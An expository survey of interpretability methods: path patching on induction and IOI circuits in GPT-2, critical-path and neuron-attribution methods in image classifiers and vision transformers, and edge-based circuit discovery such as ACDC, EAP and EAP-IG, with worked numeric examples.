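
Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested a hypothesis about induction heads. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", GPT-2 assigns a high probability to "athan" as the next token. The usual explanation involves two heads in different layers. At the first "athan", a previous-token head records that the preceding token was "N". When "N" appears again, an induction head uses that record to attend to the first "athan" and raises the score of "athan" as the next token.

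An attention head computes queries, keys and values from the residual stream. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at the current and earlier positions to set how much it attends to each, and the values determine what it copies. The queries, keys and values can each depend on different paths, so ablating an induction head, which removes all three at once, tests the explanation only crudely.

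Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used a two-layer transformer with eight attention heads per layer and no MLP blocks. Head 0.0 (layer 0, head 0) attends mainly to the previous token, and heads 1.5 and 1.6 are induction heads. They tested the model on the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 held-out web documents. For the counterfactual, they used another document drawn at random, and they defined δ as the absolute change in loss at each token. Cutting every path through the two induction heads changed the loss by 0.702 on average, and they used this value as the zero point of the scale.

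| Hypothesis | Main change | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | queries and values depend only on the token at their own position, read directly; keys depend only on head 0.0 | 28.2% |
| Positional | that token can also arrive through the first-layer heads | 48.6% |
| Long | queries and keys can use a window of three recent tokens | 55.2% |
| Final | the key of head 1.5 can also use the token at its own position | 73.5% |

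The positional refinement came from attention patterns, which showed that several first-layer heads attend partly to their own position. These heads therefore carry a transformed copy of the current token, which the induction heads could have learned to use. Allowing for this raised the proportion explained from 64.1% to 86.2% when only the value was tested, and from 48.7% to 72.6% for the query. The key improved only from 53.5% to 55.8%, but that version also excluded tokens before the previous token. The small gain suggested that those earlier tokens mattered, since they let an induction head match a run of two or more tokens instead of one.

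To find what was still missing, the researchers looked at individual tokens that the patched model predicted worse than the original did. Many were names that had already appeared in the text. They concluded that head 1.5 also does something simpler, which they call parroting, where it raises the score of earlier tokens that tend to be repeated, regardless of what came before them. The paper's figures for the long hypothesis fit this conclusion, with about 24% of the effect left unexplained on tokens where induction helps and 54% on uncommon tokens that had appeared before.

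The final hypothesis still leaves more than a quarter of the effect unexplained. A hypothesis that includes every path explains 100% by definition, so a higher score is not informative by itself. These gains are informative because each came from a small group of paths with a specific interpretation. Ablating head 1.5 would have combined the effects of its induction and its parroting in one number.

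### Tracing a circuit backwards

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested an explanation they already had, whereas Wang and colleagues had to find one for the IOI task, in which GPT-2 small has to answer "Mary" because "John" appears twice in the prompt. Wang and colleagues began at the output and worked backwards, looking at each stage for the heads that fed the ones they had just found.

Their version of path patching measures the influence of one sender head on a set of receivers, such as the final logits or the queries of certain heads. They paired each prompt with one that used the same template but three unrelated names, so no name appeared twice. The procedure for each sender is as follows.

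1. Run the model on both prompts and save all activations.
2. Run it again on the original prompt, but give the sender its activation from the other prompt and freeze all other heads at their original activations. Let the MLP blocks and layer normalisation recompute, and record the input each receiver would get.
3. Run the model once more on the original prompt, overwrite only the receivers' inputs with the recorded ones, and let everything after them respond normally.

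The drop in the margin between the two names measures how much the route from sender to receiver matters. Freezing the other heads in step 2 closes every route through them, but a route that counts as "direct" here can still run through MLP blocks.

| Receivers | Senders with a large effect | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|
| Final logits | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | name movers: copy "Mary" to the output |
| Final logits | 10.7, 11.10 | negative name movers: lower the score of "Mary" |
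| Queries of the name movers | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | S-inhibition heads: steer attention away from "John" |
| Values of the S-inhibition heads | 0.1, 3.0 | duplicate-token heads: attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Values of the S-inhibition heads | 5.5, 6.9 | induction heads: attend from the second "John" to the word after the first |
| Keys of the induction heads | 2.2, 4.11 | previous-token heads: record that "John" came just before |

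Path patching supplied the middle column, and the roles came from other experiments. For example, Wang and colleagues calculated what each name mover would output if it attended entirely to a name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they cut the routes from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

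The trace also gives some evidence about which heads compute and which relay. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads send two signals, one about which name is repeated and one about where it first appeared. They altered each signal separately and found that the margin was approximately

2.31p + 0.99t,

where p is 1 if the position signal is intact and −1 if it is inverted. Likewise, t is 1 if the name signal is intact, 0 if it concerns an unrelated name and −1 if it is inverted. Position therefore matters more. When they altered the position signal in the output of the duplicate-token and induction heads instead, the margin fell by at least 88% as much as when they altered it in the S-inhibition heads. The S-inhibition heads thus seem mainly to relay a position that earlier heads have already worked out, although they also select the second "John" as the place to read it from.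 A researcher who only ablated the S-inhibition heads might have concluded that they detect the repetition.

The trace depends on which inputs the researchers choose to follow. Wang and colleagues concentrated on the S-inhibition heads' values because these had the largest effects, but the same heads' keys led to three further heads with less distinct roles. They found the backup heads only when they repeated the first stage with the name movers removed. They also left the MLP blocks out of the trace, although the model can't do the task if all the MLP blocks after the first layer are removed.

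Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, automated the backward trace and reduced the computation it needs. A head becomes a receiver for the next stage if its effect exceeds the average by a set number of standard deviations, with a stricter threshold for earlier layers. A second threshold stops the trace from following a receiver if none of its senders has a sizeable effect. Before tracing, they discard many heads using a quick score that combines the size of a head's weights with the difference between its activations on the two prompts. This makes sense in the extreme case, because a head with identical activations on both prompts can't have any effect as a sender.

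In tests on five tasks with GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models, discarding heads first shrank the search by 56% on average and cut computation by about 60 to 93%. The quick score couldn't replace path patching, because it kept too many heads. But on one task in GPT-2 small, completing a program's documentation, the heads it selected performed better than those from path patching, even though it missed some of the heads path patching found. So the set of heads a backward trace finds may perform the task without being the only set that can.

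### The counterfactual and the direction of the test

All these results depend on the choice of counterfactual input. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues showed this with prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-", which GPT-2 small completes with a number 88.1% of the time. When they added random noise to the input of head 5.6, the figure fell to 82.5%. When they gave the head the same sentence with a different number, it was 88.0%. Head 6.1 behaved similarly. The two heads may signal that the prompt contains a number, but not which number it is. Noise removes both pieces of information, while a different number changes only which number it is.

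As with units, the result of testing a path depends on whether the researcher cuts it or restores it. In the network where f₁ has a threshold of 2, either path into f₁ looks essential when the researcher cuts it. But if the researcher starts with the counterfactual everywhere and restores only one of these paths, that path looks useless, because the input of f₁ reaches only 1 or 2.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, worked out how the two tests differ for whole units in a transformer. The residual stream provides a route around every unit, which they call its bypass. Write Y(1, 1) for the output when the unit and its bypass both carry the reference input, Y(1, 0) when only the unit does, Y(0, 1) when only the bypass does, and Y(0, 0) when neither does. Then

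effect of cutting = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1),

effect of restoring = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0),

and cutting minus restoring is the interaction between the unit and its bypass. For f₀ in the threshold network, the four outputs are 6, 2, 1 and 0. Cutting f₀ costs 5 and restoring it gains 2, so the interaction is 3. In the linear version, both effects are 8 and the interaction is zero.

In GPT-2 small, the interaction can be larger than the effect of cutting. The table shows the changes in the margin on the IOI task, with three random names as the counterfactual.

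| Head | Effect of cutting | Effect of restoring | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 (name mover) | 0.29 | 2.58 | −2.28 |
| 9.6 (name mover) | −0.47 | 1.09 | −1.56 |
| 10.0 (name mover) | 0.38 | 0.82 | −0.44 |
| 11.10 (negative name mover) | −0.83 | −0.85 | +0.02 |

Wang and colleagues found that cutting only head 9.6's direct path to the logits causes a large drop in the model's performance. Cutting all the paths through the head improves performance, so a researcher who patched only whole heads might conclude that it works against the right answer. The head's influence on later heads must more than offset its direct contribution. Negative name mover 10.7 may be part of the explanation, because it stops opposing the right answer when the name movers are missing.

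Restoring can miss heads that cutting identifies. Restoring the duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads one at a time has almost no effect, because they depend on other heads that are still processing a prompt without a repeated name. All nine of these heads rank in the top 26 by the effect of cutting, but only one does by the effect of restoring.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also proved that the interaction can't exceed the product of three quantities: how far the change of input moves the unit's output, how far it moves the bypass, and how sharply the rest of the network curves between the resulting states. Cutting and restoring should therefore give similar results when the prompts are similar, and the experiments support this. When the prompts for a grammar task differed in a single word, the rank correlation between cutting and restoring across the heads of GPT-2 small was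 0.996. On the IOI task it was 0.919 when the counterfactual swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it used three random names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with three random names was only 0.15.

The best prompt depends on what researchers want to find, so the most similar one isn't always the right choice. With the names swapped, the induction heads drop out of the top 26, including head 5.5, which ranks second with three random names. The swapped prompt still contains a repeated name, so little changes for the heads that detect repetition. It is suitable for finding heads that carry the name's identity, but not for finding how the model notices that a name is repeated.

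### Too many paths, and states that never occur

Testing every path separately is impossible in a large model. In GPT-2 small, a path at one token position can go through one of a layer's 12 heads or skip them all, then go through the MLP block or skip it, which gives 26 routes per layer. Twelve layers give 26¹², or about 10¹⁷ paths, before counting the ways that heads move information between positions. Researchers therefore test large groups of paths together or, like Wang and colleagues, look at one stage at a time. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also feed the same counterfactual to all the unimportant paths, which lets them compute a term such as f₀(c) once and reuse it.

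Medical researchers face a more basic obstacle because a patient either receives a treatment or doesn't, so nobody can observe an intermediate variable, such as the patient's aspirin intake, in both states at once. Separating the 2 from the 6 in the four-path example requires both states, since f₀ must send its reference value along one route and its counterfactual value along another. In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) derived conditions under which researchers can still recover the effect of a path. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains that their criterion depends on "recanting witnesses", which are variables that the treatment directly affects and that lie both on a chosen path and on one outside the chosen set. If there are no hidden variables, researchers can identify the path-specific effect from data exactly when there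 is no recanting witness.

In the four-path example, f₀ is a recanting witness for the path x → f₀ → f₁ → y. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (2025) divides the total effect in a graph of this shape into three components instead of four. In the linear example, these would be 1 for the direct path, 3 for the path through f₁ alone, and 8 for the two paths through f₀ combined. Observational data would give the ablation effect of f₀, but not how much of it comes from each of those two paths.

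A neural network allows the division because a researcher can run it on both inputs, save both activations of f₀ and send each to a different reader. But this can put the network into states that it never reaches on its own. On the inputs 0 and 1, A is always either 0 or 3, while cutting one of the paths into f₁ gives f₁ an input of 1 or 2. Two versions of f₁ show why this matters:

| | f₁(a) = 3 · max(0, a − 2) | f₁(a) = a |
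|---|---|---|
| Output of f₁ when a = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output of f₁ when a = 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cost of cutting x → f₁ | 3 | 1 |
| Cost of cutting f₀ → f₁ | 3 | 2 |

On both inputs, every part of the network has the same activation in the two versions, but the path effects differ. The difference comes entirely from how f₁ responds to the values 1 and 2, which it never receives when the network runs normally on these inputs.

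Feeding the same counterfactual to all the unimportant paths reduces this problem. Suppose three units compute the same function and a later unit averages their outputs. If all three receive the same counterfactual, the average is one the network produces naturally on that input, whereas three different counterfactuals may give an average that no input produces. The problem remains wherever a reference path meets a counterfactual one, as in f₁. A large path effect is therefore more convincing if it persists across several counterfactuals that keep the receiving unit within its usual range.

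## How are critical paths found in image classifiers?

Path patching can test a path only after someone has proposed one. VGG-16, a plain layered image classifier, has 13 convolutional layers with 64 to 512 channels each. Picking one channel from every layer gives about 2 × 10³¹ paths, far too many to test. Researchers have instead looked for the few channels or neurons that matter most for a particular image, and called these a critical path. Usually this is a list of units, and nobody has tested the connections between them.

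### A gate on every channel

Much of this work builds on distillation guided routing, which Wang, Su and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*. They gave every channel of a trained network a gate λ, a number that multiplies the channel's output. A gate of 0 removes the channel and a gate of 1 leaves it unchanged. Gates can't be negative, because reversing the sign of a channel's output would change the later activations drastically. For each image x, the method looks for the gates that minimise

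L(f(x), f(x; Λ)) + γ Σ λ.

Here f(x) gives the intact network's class probabilities, f(x; Λ) gives its class probabilities with the gates Λ applied, and L is the cross-entropy between the two. The second term is an L1 penalty, which sums the gates and pushes them towards zero, with γ set to 0.05. The loss doesn't use the correct label, so if the network mistakes a cat for a dog, the gates are optimized to reproduce that wrong prediction.

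All gates start at 1, and the method adjusts them in 30 steps of gradient descent. Among the steps that kept the network's top prediction, it picks the one with the lowest objective value and uses the gates from that step. Channels whose gates are still above zero count as critical.

On ImageNet, this kept an average of 13.51% of VGG-16's channels. Top-1 accuracy stayed at 70.79% because the method rejects any gates that change the top prediction. That rule doesn't cover top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the five most probable, but it fell only from 89.99% to 88.54%. Under the same rule, greedy pruning by the size of weights or activations kept about 89% of the channels. According to a supplement to the paper, the method kept 22.43% of channels in AlexNet and 12.02% in a 50-layer residual network.

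These percentages depend partly on the settings. With the learning rate and momentum that Wang, Su and colleagues chose, the penalty alone takes about 29 steps to bring a gate from 1 to 0. A slightly shorter run would probably have kept many more channels.

In a separate test, they disabled each image's critical channels in the intact network, starting with those that had the largest gates. Disabling the top 1% of these channels, only five or six of VGG-16's 4,224 convolutional channels per image, lowered top-1 accuracy by 33.84 points. The channels differ from image to image, so this doesn't mean that the whole network depends on the same five or six.

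Distillation guided routing identifies critical units. Wang, Su and colleagues linked the critical channels of neighbouring layers to form a "routing path", but they did not test any edge. Suppose the method keeps channels p and q in one layer and r and s in the next. The list of critical channels is the same whether r depends on p and s on q, or r on q and s on p. A gate can't distinguish these cases, because it scales a channel's output to every channel that receives it. The list also doesn't distinguish relays from computing units, since e, u and v in the chain network would all count as critical.

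### Neurons that pruning switches on

Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, found a problem with the objective. In a network with ReLU neurons, many neurons output zero on any given image. These inactive neurons contribute nothing to the response, and each has a Shapley value of zero within its layer. But if an active neuron was keeping an inactive one at zero, pruning the active neuron can switch the inactive one on. The pruned network may then reach the original answer using neurons that did not contribute to it in the full network.

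A small network shows how this can happen. Suppose that h = 1 on the image under study, and

c = ReLU(h), n = ReLU(1 − h), y = c + n.

In the intact network, c = 1 and n = 0, so y = 1. If a researcher removes h and c, n rises to 1 and y stays at 1. The smallest set of neurons that preserves the output is therefore n alone, even though h and c produced the original output while n was inactive.

Here, n is a backup in the sense used earlier. Someone who wants to know every way the network can produce the answer needs to find n, but n did not produce the output for this image.

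To show how badly the objective can mislead, Khakzar and colleagues built a greedy algorithm that fails on purpose:

1. Estimate how much removing each neuron would change the response.
2. Remove the neuron with the smallest estimate that isn't zero.
3. Recalculate the estimates and repeat until only the desired number of neurons is left.

Step 2 keeps silent neurons, which an ordinary pruning algorithm would remove first. When the researchers ran the algorithm on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images and kept 10% of the neurons, about 69% of those kept had been silent in the intact network.

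Khakzar and colleagues designed the algorithm to find such neurons, so the 69% shows that the objective permits selecting them but doesn't measure how often ordinary pruning goes wrong. Distillation guided routing did much better. About 8% of the neurons it selected had been silent when the gates started at 1, as in the original work, and the share was higher when they started at random values between 0 and 1. The likely reason is that a gate on a silent neuron multiplies zero, so at first it doesn't affect the prediction and the penalty lowers it. Random gates disturb the activations before the search begins, which can switch silent neurons on.

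The critique therefore applies more to the pruning objective than to the published results. Still, a method whose answer can be sensible or poor depending on the starting point needs a further check.

### Selecting neurons by their contribution

Khakzar and colleagues proposed to score each neuron by its contribution to the intact network's response and to keep the highest-scoring neurons. Write Φ for the response, such as the score of the predicted class, and a for a neuron's activation. Their first score is a Taylor estimate of the ablation effect:

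|Φ(intact) − Φ(a set to 0)| ≈ |a · ∂Φ/∂a|.

The method takes the slope of the response at the neuron's current activation and assumes that the slope stays the same between there and zero. It can score every neuron with one forward pass and one backward pass.

The second score, the neuron integrated gradient, averages the slope over a range of activations:

cⱼ = aⱼ ∫₀¹ ∂Φ(αa)/∂aⱼ dα.

Here a is the list of all activations in neuron j's layer, and α scales them together from zero to their actual values. Khakzar and colleagues approximated the integral with 50 steps. The scores in a layer add up to the difference between the intact response and the response with the whole layer set to zero. If α scaled only neuron j, the neuron's score would instead be its ordinary ablation effect.

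The two scores can disagree about duplicates. Suppose d₁ and d₂ are duplicate AND units, both equal to 1, and

y = 0.2 + 0.8 · min(d₁ + d₂, 1).

The sum is 2, well above the cap of 1, so a small change in either unit has no effect and the Taylor estimate for each is zero. When both units rise together from zero, the slope is 0.8 for the first half of the rise and zero after that. Each unit's integrated gradient is therefore 0.4, the same as its Shapley value.

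Both scores include the neuron's activation as a factor, so a silent neuron always scores zero and is never selected. This solves the problem with pruning, but it also means neither score can be used to find a backup that is silent in the intact network.

The evidence for the resulting pathways is indirect. Khakzar and colleagues restricted VGG-16 to 2% of its neurons and generated an image that maximised the response. For a photograph of figs, the images generated from pathways selected by contribution showed recognisable figs. Those from pathways selected by pruning resembled noise, except when distillation guided routing started with its gates at 1.

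They also used the pathways to rank pixels, removed the highest-ranked pixels from the CIFAR-10 images and retrained a small residual network. Accuracy fell further than when they ranked pixels by applying integrated gradients directly to the image (the area under the accuracy curve was 0.574, compared with 0.741). GradCAM, an older method, did about as well, at 0.584. To rank the pixels, they held all neurons outside the pathway at their original activations. This keeps the response to the image the same whichever neurons are on the pathway, so the procedure can't show that the pathway is sufficient. Like the gates, the two scores identify units but don't test the edges.

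### Conductance

Conductance, from Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, measures how much of the input's influence on the output flows through a unit. It starts from integrated gradients for the input. The researcher changes the image gradually from a baseline x′, usually a black image, to the actual image x, and adds up the effect of each pixel along the way. The chain rule splits that effect among the units of any hidden layer. For a unit h,

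conductance of h = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h)(∂h/∂xᵢ) dα.

F is the network's output, i runs over the pixels, and the derivatives are taken at the intermediate image x′ + α(x − x′). One derivative measures how the pixel affects the unit, and the other measures how the unit affects the output. The neuron integrated gradient scales a layer's activations directly, whereas conductance changes them only by changing the image. The conductances in each layer add up to F(x) − F(x′).

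Like the gates, conductance can't distinguish a relay from a computing unit. In the chain network, the same flow passes through e, u and v, so each has a conductance of 0.8.

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested the measure on an Inception network with 5,484 channels in the layers they studied. For each of 100 ImageNet images, they disabled the channels with the highest conductance until the prediction changed. This took 3.7 channels on average and never more than 16. With an earlier measure, which leaves out how the input affects the unit, disabling the top ten channels changed the prediction for only five images.

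Conductance also correlated with the effect of disabling channels one at a time (0.79), but activation multiplied by gradient correlated more strongly (0.92). Dhamdhere and colleagues point out that removing one channel at a time resembles taking a gradient, so this test favours activation times gradient. Conductance did better in another test, where they trained classifiers to distinguish five classes using only five channels. Average accuracy was 68.9% with channels selected by conductance and 56.9% with channels selected by activation times gradient.

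Conductance is a score for single units. The chain rule could split the flow further, by edge or by whole path, but the number of terms would grow as fast as the number of paths.

### Critical decision paths

Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *NPC*, selected neurons by layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts with the score of the predicted class and passes it backwards through the network. In the basic rule, which Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023) give in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

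Rⱼ = Σₖ (xⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ xᵢwᵢₖ) Rₖ.

Here xⱼ is the activation of neuron j, wⱼₖ is its weight into neuron k, and Rₖ is the relevance of k. If a neuron with a relevance of 0.8 receives contributions of 3 and 1, it passes back 0.6 and 0.2. The total relevance in every layer equals the original score. Under this rule, a neuron with zero activation has no relevance, so it can't be selected.

Xie and colleagues built a critical decision path by selecting the most relevant neurons in each layer until their total relevance exceeded a fraction α of the class score. They then zeroed either the neurons on each image's path or all the others, and counted how many predictions changed. The table gives the results at the values of α they chose for later experiments.

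| Network and images | Neurons on the path | Predictions changed by zeroing the path | Predictions changed by zeroing the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-layer network, MNIST | 12.8% | 95.8% | 1.9% |
| 12-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 20.9% | 100% | 0% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 17.9% | 100% | 0.1% |
| AlexNet, house numbers | 23.0% | 100% | 2.1% |
| VGG-16, ten ImageNet classes | 41.1% | 99.3% | 12.5% |

The last column shows that in the first four networks, removing more than three quarters of the neurons caused almost no change in the predictions. The large effect of zeroing the path is therefore not due only to the number of neurons in it, because the rest of the network has more.

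Zeroing only the most relevant fifth of each path changed 97.9% of VGG-16's predictions on CIFAR-10, but only 9.1% of the 12-layer network's. Xie and colleagues conclude that all the neurons on the 12-layer network's paths are important. The parts of each path may instead compensate for each other, and zeroing them in pairs would help test this.

Relevance propagation calculates a relevance value for every edge, but the definition of a critical decision path leaves out these values and keeps only a set of neurons for each layer.

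### Paths as a tool for testing networks

Software engineers measure how thoroughly they have tested a program by checking how many of the routes through its code their tests have used. Xie and colleagues wanted a similar measure for neural networks. They grouped the training images of each class by the similarity of their critical decision paths and merged each group's paths into one typical path. A set of test images scores higher if its paths cover a wider range of similarity to the typical ones. In most of their experiments, the score rose as they replaced ordinary test images with ones the network got wrong.

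Hashemifar and colleagues used relevance to look for faulty neurons, much as programmers can locate a bug by finding lines of code that run often in failed tests and rarely in successful ones. One standard formula, Tarantula, divides a line's rate in failed tests by the sum of its rates in failed and successful tests. A neuron that is active and relevant in 80% of failures and 20% of successes would score 0.8. Hashemifar and colleagues linked the highest-scoring neurons in each layer into a suspicious path, then altered images to activate that path and checked whether the network misclassified them.

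The best version of the method had a fault detection rate of 96.75%, compared with 89.90% for an earlier method that looks at neurons individually. But this version altered the images in stages, activating one layer after another. Altering images for the suspicious paths by ordinary gradient ascent gave a rate of only 60.61%. The improvement therefore depends heavily on how the images were altered, and it is weak evidence that the neurons form a path.

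Paths can also help detect adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make the network give a wrong answer. Wang, Su and colleagues found that the gates for such an image resemble those for the original in early layers and those for the wrong class in late layers. A classifier using only the gates, trained on one image per class, distinguished altered from unaltered images with an AUC of 0.905.

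Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks*, extended this to noise and to images unlike the training data. Their paths have exactly one neuron or channel per layer. The search starts from a random path, swaps one unit at a time, and keeps a swap if activations along the new path better separate normal images from anomalies. The final detector combines the results of 21 paths for each class.

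In one test, they searched for paths in a CIFAR-10 classifier using one set of foreign images, then tested the detector on photographs of house numbers. The detector caught 90.7% of these at a setting meant to accept 95% of normal images, compared with 87.8% for the best earlier method. For comparison, they also drew single-neuron paths at random from the critical decision paths of Xie and colleagues. In VGG-16, detection with these random paths caught 55.3% of one type of adversarial image, compared with 99.7% for the paths from the search.

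Zhao and colleagues selected their paths for this purpose, so the advantage isn't surprising. It also doesn't mean that the units on those paths matter more to the network's decisions, because a neuron could be an excellent sign of an anomaly even if removing it had no effect on any classification. Each path is a sequence of units, one per layer, and the search never tests the edges between them.

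### Neuron paths in vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. In *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for one influential neuron in each MLP block. They picked the best neuron in the first layer, then the second-layer neuron that worked best with it, and so on to the last layer. They never revised an earlier choice, so this method may miss the best combination.

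To compare combinations, they defined a joint attribution score. If the chosen neurons have activations w₁ to w_N and F is the probability of the correct class, the score is

(w₁ + … + w_N) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂w₁ + … + ∂F/∂w_N) dα,

where α scales all the chosen activations together from zero to their actual values.

This score differs from the fall in probability caused by removing the neurons, because the formula multiplies every activation by every slope. Calculating the fall would require multiplying each activation by only its own slope before adding. A neuron can therefore raise the score just by being very active. Suppose F = 0.3w₁, so that w₂ has no influence, and both activations are 1. Removing both neurons lowers F by 0.3, but the score is (1 + 1) × 0.3 = 0.6. If w₂ were 9, the score would be 3. In the largest model, the average score was 1.0086, although no removal can lower a probability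 by more than 1.

Removing the neurons is a better test. The next table shows how accuracy changed when Wang, Liu and colleagues zeroed or doubled the chosen neurons. The influence pattern, an earlier method, picks the neuron with the largest integrated gradient in each layer.

| Model | Zeroing the most active neurons | Zeroing the influence pattern | Zeroing the neuron path | Doubling the neuron path |
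|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | +0.07% | −0.50% | −2.40% | +2.04% |
| ViT-B-32 | −0.15% | −1.24% | −3.81% | +3.06% |
| ViT-L-32 | +0.16% | −1.41% | −5.28% | +5.02% |
| MAE-B-16 | −2.80% | −15.67% | −26.50% | +7.28% |

Despite the flaw in the score, the neurons the search found were more influential than those from either alternative. Removing just 12 neurons from ViT-B-16, which has 12 MLP blocks, caused a noticeable fall of 2.4%. MAE-B-16 has nearly the same structure but was first trained by a different method, and it depended far more on its chosen neurons. The gains from doubling are less impressive than they look, because the search used the correct label to find neurons that favour it.

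The researchers also kept a few neurons per layer from the paths for each class and zeroed random shares of the others. Accuracy on new images held up well, and keeping the top five per layer worked better than keeping more. If they chose which neurons to keep according to each test image's true class, as their description suggests, that choice would have given the network information about the answer. They left the attention heads intact, so the result concerns redundancy among MLP neurons only.

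Wang, Liu and colleagues identified units, although they describe the neurons as a path along which information flows. To compute their score, they set every chosen neuron to a fixed value, so a chosen neuron in layer 5 can't respond to the one in layer 4, and the score leaves out any signal between them. The residual stream lets each neuron's output bypass the later neurons, so twelve neurons that never affect one another could have the same score as a true chain.

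### Methods that use the connections

*Cluster Paths* (2025) uses "path" to mean the sequence of clusters, one per layer, that an image falls into, rather than a route through the network's wiring. One classifier of celebrity photographs predicted "Blond Hair" for every image on the path 4→0→0→2. Such paths can reveal that a network treats two groups of images differently, but they don't identify a unit or edge that a researcher could remove.

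In *Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network*, Lyu, Pang and Wang (2024) follow the connections in VGG-16 from a single pixel. They use the network's filters to calculate how the pixel's signal spreads to the channels of each layer, keeping open only the routes that ReLU and pooling left open on the original image. This gives a bundle of whole paths from the pixel to a channel. In the images they show, the largest bundles mostly led to the channels that mattered most for the classification.

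However, the calculation adds 1 to every filter weight so that the signal grows from layer to layer. This turns a weight of −0.5 into +0.5, making an inhibitory connection excitatory. The bundles therefore show where a pixel's signal could go, but their sizes don't measure its actual effect.

*ConceptFlow* (2025) comes closest to testing edges. It traces how simple visual concepts in one layer feed into more complex ones in the next, then prunes the connections that carry them. Accuracy fell steeply as it pruned more of them. Because each step removes many connections at once, this result shows that they matter as a group, but not which route through them the network needs for a particular image.

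## How are important subnetworks found in language models?

Studies of image classifiers mostly produce lists of units. Researchers who study language models now usually search for the connections between units (edges) as well, because a list of units gives little information about how a transformer's units are connected. Suppose a search selects 20 attention heads, two in each of ten layers. These heads form 180 pairs that span different layers, and the earlier head in each pair can feed into the later one through three inputs (queries, keys and values). This makes 540 possible edges, and the list of heads doesn't show which of them matter.

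### What counts as an edge

The residual stream makes edges easy to define. Layer normalisation aside, the input of a later unit v is the token embedding plus the outputs of all earlier units, and the edge from u to v is u's term in that sum. To patch the edge, a researcher changes that term for v alone:

new input of v = old input of v − u + u′,

where u′ is the unit's output on a corrupted prompt. Every other reader still receives u. This is a simple form of path patching, but it affects all the paths that run through the edge, not just one.

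*Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (Wei, Dunbar and Penn, 2026) gives a formula for the number of edges in a transformer, counting each head's queries, keys and values separately. By this formula, GPT-2 small, which has 156 heads and MLP blocks in total, has 32,491 edges, and a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, like Llama-3.1-8B, has about 1.6 million. The main methods for finding important subnetworks differ in how they avoid testing every combination of edges.

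### Greedy search

Most current methods derive from ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). ACDC automates the backward trace that Wang and colleagues did by hand for the IOI task.

1. Choose a set of prompts, a corrupted version of each, and a metric. The usual metric is the KL divergence, which measures how far the subnetwork's predictions are from the full model's.
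2. Start with the full graph and visit the units in reverse order, beginning at the output.
3. At each unit, patch one incoming edge. If the metric changes by less than a threshold, delete the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
4. Repeat for the unit's other incoming edges, then move to the next unit, until the search reaches the input.

Working backwards saves effort because a unit that has lost all its outgoing edges can no longer affect the output, so the search can skip its inputs.

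*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) says that ACDC rediscovered the complete circuits for IOI and for a task about comparing years. The original ACDC paper makes a weaker claim, that ACDC recovers most of a known language-model circuit. It also reports that ACDC fully recovers the circuits of toy models when the deleted signals are replaced with zero.

The result can depend on the order in which the search tests edges. Suppose a network has two duplicate AND units, either of which is enough to produce the behaviour. Deleting the first unit's edge to the output changes nothing, so the search removes it. Deleting the second unit's edge would then destroy the behaviour, so the search keeps it. If it tested them in the reverse order, it would keep the first unit's edge instead. The search may also do a great deal of damage by removing a hundred edges whose individual effects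 are each just below the threshold.

The other limitation is the amount of computation required. ACDC runs a forward pass for each edge it tests, so testing the full graph of the larger model above could take more than a million passes for each batch of prompts.

### Estimating every edge at once

Edge attribution patching, or EAP, replaces these experiments with a calculation. It scores each edge by

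s(u→v) = (u − u′) · ∂L/∂(input of v).

The first factor is the difference between u's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts. The second is the gradient of the metric L with respect to v's input on the clean prompt, which measures how sensitive L is to small changes in that input. The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. An edge therefore scores zero if u's output is the same on both prompts, or if small changes to v's input don't affect L. A few passes through the model are enough to score all the edges, however many there are.

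Like the Taylor estimate for neurons in image classifiers, EAP assumes a constant slope, in this case between the clean and corrupted activations. Suppose v has a single input x, which is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and v's activation is the output. If v = min(x, 1), the slope at x = 3 is zero because v is saturated. EAP therefore scores the edge 3 × 0 = 0, although patching it lowers the output from 1 to 0. A unit that responds only above a threshold causes the opposite error, an overestimate of the effect.

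EAP-IG reduces both errors by averaging the gradient over m points between the two prompts, as integrated gradients does for image classifiers:

s(u→v) = (u − u′) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L/∂(input of v at point k).

| Response of v | True effect of patching | EAP | EAP-IG, 5 points | EAP-IG, 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(x, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.96 |
| max(0, x − 2) | 1 | 3 | 1.2 | 1.02 |

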